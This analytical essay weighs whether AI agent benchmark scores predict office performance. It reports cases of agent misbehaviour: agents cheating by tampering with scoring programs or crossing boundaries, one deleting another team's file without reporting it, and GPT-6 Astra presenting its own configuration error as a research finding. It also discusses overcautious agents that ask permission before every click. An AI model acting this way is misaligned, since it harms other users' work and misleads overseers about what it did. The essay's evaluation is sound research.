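Agents sometimes break a rule because that is the shortest way to the goal. Since December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the AI security company's safety tests, has included the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models Gray Swan had tested, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and says the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and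 Anthropic.

Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, the agent has to free up storage shared by several software teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This closely resembles the case of the deleted customer record.

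Other scenarios probably resemble office work less. A ServiceNow administrator's job has no scoring program to tamper with, though it may have targets, such as the number of tickets closed. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, so a company can't check how closely they match its own work. A test of cheating also presumably needs tasks with an available shortcut, which much routine work doesn't have. The results therefore don't show that Gemini 3.8 Flash would mishandle 63% of a company's tickets.

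The differences between models are more informative, because every model faced the same scenarios. Astra and Sol are too close to rank, but the gap between 1% and 63% is large. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in well over half of its runs in Gray Swan's test, had the best score of the sixteen systems on CRM-Agent-Bench, so a company that relied on that leaderboard alone would choose it. The results are compatible, because an agent restricted to a set of customer-service functions has far fewer opportunities to cheat than one with broad access to a computer.

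### Do strict rules punish initiative?

ST-WebAgentBench's strict-execution rules forbid an agent from changing existing information without an explicit instruction. An agent that fixes an obvious typo in a customer's postcode while entering an order would therefore lose all credit for the order, even though a good employee would make the same correction. Its completion-under-policy score would be the same if it had deleted the customer. An agent trained to maximise such a score might become obedient and not very useful.

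Levy and colleagues reply that the measure penalises excessive caution as well as recklessness, since an agent that refuses or stops without finishing gets no credit. Results from CRM-Agent-Bench, which uses similar scoring, support them, as 644 runs that broke no prohibition still failed. ST-WebAgentBench also lets an unsure agent ask the user at any time.

The simulated user in ST-WebAgentBench approves every request automatically, so an agent that asks permission before each click uses more steps but is not otherwise penalized. A real manager would soon stop using such an agent. The checker also compares the agent's question with a prescribed wording and allows only small differences, so an agent that asks sensibly in its own words could be marked as not having asked.

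The objection is strongest for small, reversible changes and weak for deletions, payments and disclosures, where most companies would want an agent to stop and ask even if its guess is usually right. A score that weighted violations by the harm they do would separate these two kinds of cases. ST-WebAgentBench reports a "risk ratio" for each kind of rule, but it divides the number of violations by the number of rules, so it measures how often agents break rules, not how much damage results.

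## Whether a benchmark score predicts performance at work

A company that reads that an agent scored 98% on office tasks may reason as follows:

1. The tasks in the test resemble the job.
2. The test environment resembles the workplace.
3. The checker counts what an employer would count.
4. An agent that succeeds once will succeed again.
5. Therefore, the company can give the work to an agent with a high score.

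Any of the four premises can be false while the others are true. Most benchmarks support one or two of them well, so it matters which benchmark the score comes from.

### Do the tasks resemble the job?

Some researchers took their tasks from people who do the work. Dai and colleagues interviewed Salesforce users, and Bedi and colleagues watched hospital staff for more than 100 hours. EnterpriseClawBench goes further by using requests that employees had already sent to an agent. Zhong and colleagues took these requests from three months of sessions at an AI startup with more than 100 employees, who message the agent in the company's chat, upload files and expect finished documents back.

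But turning real requests into a benchmark changes them. The researchers' software recovered 5,291 candidate tasks from the archive and kept 852, about 16%. It dropped tasks that failed its checks for missing files or reliance on the network, and tasks that didn't make sense on their own. It also rewrote each conversation as a single instruction. The resulting test leaves out the exchanges in which an employee reviews a draft and asks for changes, which are probably a large part of how people use agents. It also contains only work that somebody thought an agent might be able to do.

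The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.663 out of 1 on a hand-checked subset of 120 tasks drawn from one startup's real requests. The score is much weaker evidence of how agents would perform at an insurer or a hospital, because the largest groups of tasks came from product management and engineering. Agents did worse on marketing and finance, where the work depended more on the company's own conventions. Since the data are private, outsiders cannot test newer models or judge how typical the tasks are.

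Doing well on separate tasks also doesn't guarantee doing well at a job. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the same agents on business questions with fixed answers and on simulations that require a series of decisions or a long-term plan. In one simulation, the agent sets a firm's staffing and project schedule and earns money according to how well the plan works. With GPT-4.1 as the model, a method that builds a playbook from earlier successes scored highest of nine methods on easy calculations, at 96.3%, but earned the least in the simulation, 2.9 million against 7.8 million for plain step-by-step reasoning. Both the model and the simulation are limited.

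ORGWorld resembles a job more closely because it simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and company rules apply. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. The leading models are nearly indistinguishable on Artificial Analysis' short office tasks, so a company choosing between them would learn more from a test like ORGWorld.

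### Does the test environment resemble the workplace?

WorkArena and SCUBA run on the vendors' live products, so an agent faces the same menus and forms as an employee. The shared software is a good reason to expect scores to predict performance at work. But a workplace also has half-finished files, loosely worded instructions and security settings, all of which a benchmark usually controls.

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, tested an agent under much less controlled conditions. Eight blind people who normally use a screen reader (a program that reads the screen aloud) installed the agent on their own computers and used it in their everyday work for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them.

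Many of the failures were on small jobs. The agent could set narrow margins in Word but failed on custom ones, which require opening a dialog and filling in several fields. When asked for a 15 by 15 table, it stopped at the edge of the grid that Word displays. When asked to create a new sheet in Excel and return to the previous one, it created the sheet but lost track of the previous one.

The diary study's result is close to GPT-5's average of 57.6% on OSWorld in repeated runs by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the harness, operating system and tasks all differ. Many of the participants' commands also look easier than OSWorld's tasks, so one might have expected a higher score.

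The 52.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often agents succeed in offices. Kodandaram and colleagues give a 95% interval of 49.8% to 55.3%, but it treats every command as independent. The commands came from only eight people and amounted to 304 different requests, so the real uncertainty is larger. The participants also chose which tasks to try. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped giving the agent a type of task after it had failed repeatedly. The agent's success rate would probably have been lower across all the tasks they wanted done. However, GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models are much better at finding controls on a screen.

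The harness that runs the model also affects performance. In EnterpriseClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three harnesses and 0.458 in a fourth, called Hermes. Zhong and colleagues found that Hermes often held up the model's actions for approval, passed blocked work to helper agents and cut off long records before the agent had written its file. Some runs produced no usable document.

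A cautious company would add approval checks, so a score from a harness that lets the agent run any script may overstate how well the agent would perform there, even if the tasks and software are identical. The only good remedy is to test the agent with the harness and permissions it will have at work.

### Does the checker count what an employer counts?

A benchmark score mostly does predict how well an agent will handle record-keeping at work. If an employer wants a ticket to have the right priority, a checker that reads the priority from the database measures the right thing. The checker can still be wrong, and most such checkers don't test whether the agent broke rules or made changes nobody requested.

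Documents are harder to grade. EnterpriseClawBench first applies fixed rules, such as whether the file opens and has the right format. A language model then grades the contents for accuracy, relevance, depth, usefulness and communication. Zhong and colleagues compared the model's grades with people's on 48 pieces of work. On text, the two agreed well (a correlation of 0.79). On slides, web pages and other visual work, the correlation was −0.26, so the model tended, if anything, to give higher grades to work that people rated lower. With only 24 visual items, the true correlation could easily be zero, but even then the model's grades would not predict people's.

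The agents generally did better on communication and relevance than on accuracy. They often failed to find the key information in a large file or lost it later in the run. A score of 0.663 doesn't mean that about 66% of the documents were fit to use, because a well-written report with the wrong figure in it can earn marks for communication and relevance but may still be unusable to an employer.

Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, used a stricter standard. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, it took 322 jobs that clients had paid for and accepted from human freelancers. Experts wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and marked the critical ones. A job could count as complete only if the agent met every critical criterion. This is much closer to how a client decides whether to accept work, although the criteria are still an expert's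 reconstruction of what the client wanted.

### Does success repeat?

If nobody changes the model or the software, an agent's average score over hundreds of tasks predicts roughly how many similar tasks it will complete next month, but not which ones. Pass^k and the share of task types on which an agent solves every instance give some indication of which ones, but few benchmarks report either measure.

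In the diary study, after the agent had trouble with advanced formatting in Word, some participants stopped asking for similar edits in OneNote, without knowing whether those would work. People seem to generalise from an agent's failures, so they can stop giving an unreliable agent tasks it would have done well.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested the conclusion more directly by giving agents its own staff's work and grading the results as it would an employee's. The idea began with its *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which a researcher tried to get agents to do tasks from his regular work. The agents failed all of them.

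Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the larger version from October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

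Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. According to Hong and colleagues, the staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length that was too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

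Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that the newer versions also fell short of the employee standard, as did the four other models tested. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but they evidently weren't acceptable replacements for this organisation's staff.

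It is less clear how far this finding applies to other offices. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and the agents did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Most WorkArena tasks are even more clearly defined. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against using agents unsupervised for research and design than against using them to update records.

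The test's design also tends to make agents look bad. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that agents can do, the score will reflect only the work that remains difficult for agents.

### Measuring the agent and its reviewers together

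All of this evidence concerns agents working alone, but few companies need agents to work alone. READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues propose, evaluates an agent together with the people who review its work. Before deployment, it measures how often the combined system gets a case right, how much human time that takes, and what it costs.

The company first defines success for its own workflow, which can include following procedure and citing evidence as well as reaching the right answer. It also sets a target $Y$ for reliability. A review policy $\pi$ is a rule for when a person steps in, such as "a clinician checks every answer with confidence below 90%". If $R(\pi)$ is the share of cases that the agent and its reviewers get right under that policy, and $C(\pi)$ is the average cost per case, READY looks for the policy that solves

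$$\min_{\pi} C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \ge Y$$

The company then tests that policy on cases that weren't used to choose it. It can also set a limit on the most damaging errors. Sometimes no policy reaches the target, which is useful to know before deployment.

Two agents with the same benchmark score can need different amounts of human review at work. Suppose each gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, a score of 80%, at a company that needs 950 right, and reviewers correct every error they look at. If the first agent's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, reviewers must check about 750 cases to find 150 of its 200 errors. If 150 of the second agent's errors are among the 300 answers it is least confident in, reviewers need to check only those 300.

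READY's estimates hold only under the earlier premises that the test cases are a fair sample of the real ones and that the company's definition of success is right. But a company can meet both conditions far more easily with its own cases than with a public benchmark.

The main gap is that the evidence so far comes from one workflow, in which agents audited patient records without changing anything. The researchers could therefore apply different review policies to the same saved answers. That method doesn't work for an agent that edits live records and asks for approval halfway through, because the reviewer's decision affects what the agent does next. Each policy would then need new runs or a simulation, which would take much more work.

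### When a low score understates an agent

Companies can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an agent because of a low score, often one that is out of date. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, tested in the same update, got 6.3% and 8.3%, so a company's view of agents could depend on which current model it tried.

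Speed also changes between models, and success rates don't measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These appear to be partial scores, and the times come from a simulation.

A restrictive set-up can lower an agent's score as much as using an old model. Testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 only in Hermes would have led to underrating it by about a quarter. On WorkArena, GPT-5 scored 13 points higher in the run that allowed 30 steps than in one that probably allowed 15.

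Scores for agents working alone also don't measure what a person can add. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a guide for screen-reader users instead of letting it operate the computer. The researchers tried its instructions on 45 tasks from Windows Agent Arena, a test of ordinary Windows work, and could ask for new instructions up to three times when a step proved impossible. The paper reports a final success rate of 96.6%, although no whole number of tasks out of 45 gives exactly that figure. Of the completed tasks, 25 needed at least one round of extra help and would have counted as failures without it. An older agent working alone had completed 19.5% of the full set, but the two results differ in both the model and the human involvement, so they can't show how much each contributed.

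The participants in the diary study wanted this kind of help as well. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me", and others asked for explanations of unfamiliar menus or a way out when they got stuck. The success rate counts all 431 commands that GPT-5 left partly done as failures, though it got 68.3% of the way through them on average. Some of them might have saved time for a user who could see what remained, but they might have slowed down a blind user who first had to work out what the agent had changed.

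A simple calculation shows how much success a company needs if people check everything. Let $h$ be the time a person takes to do a task, $c$ the time to check the agent's version, and $p$ the chance that it is acceptable. If the person redoes every failed task from the beginning, the expected time is $c + (1-p)h$. This is less than $h$ when

$$p > \frac{c}{h}$$

If a task takes a person an hour and checking the agent's result takes five minutes, the agent saves time if it succeeds more than about 8% of the time. If checking takes 45 minutes, it has to succeed more than 75% of the time. An agent that succeeds half the time is worth using for the first kind of work but not the second. Agents are most useful where results are slow to produce and quick to verify, such as a reconciliation that must balance to zero, and least useful where checking means redoing the work.

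Many workers already seem to find it worthwhile to delegate some tasks to AI. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports a survey in which a fifth of workers said that AI now does all or mostly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such tasks were analysing data (7.1%), reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). The survey doesn't show how good the results were or whether anyone checked them.

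The calculation also assumes that the check catches every error and that a failed attempt does no harm. Neither assumption is safe when the agent works in live software, where a payment or deletion may take effect before anyone checks it. There, the check has to come before the agent commits the change.
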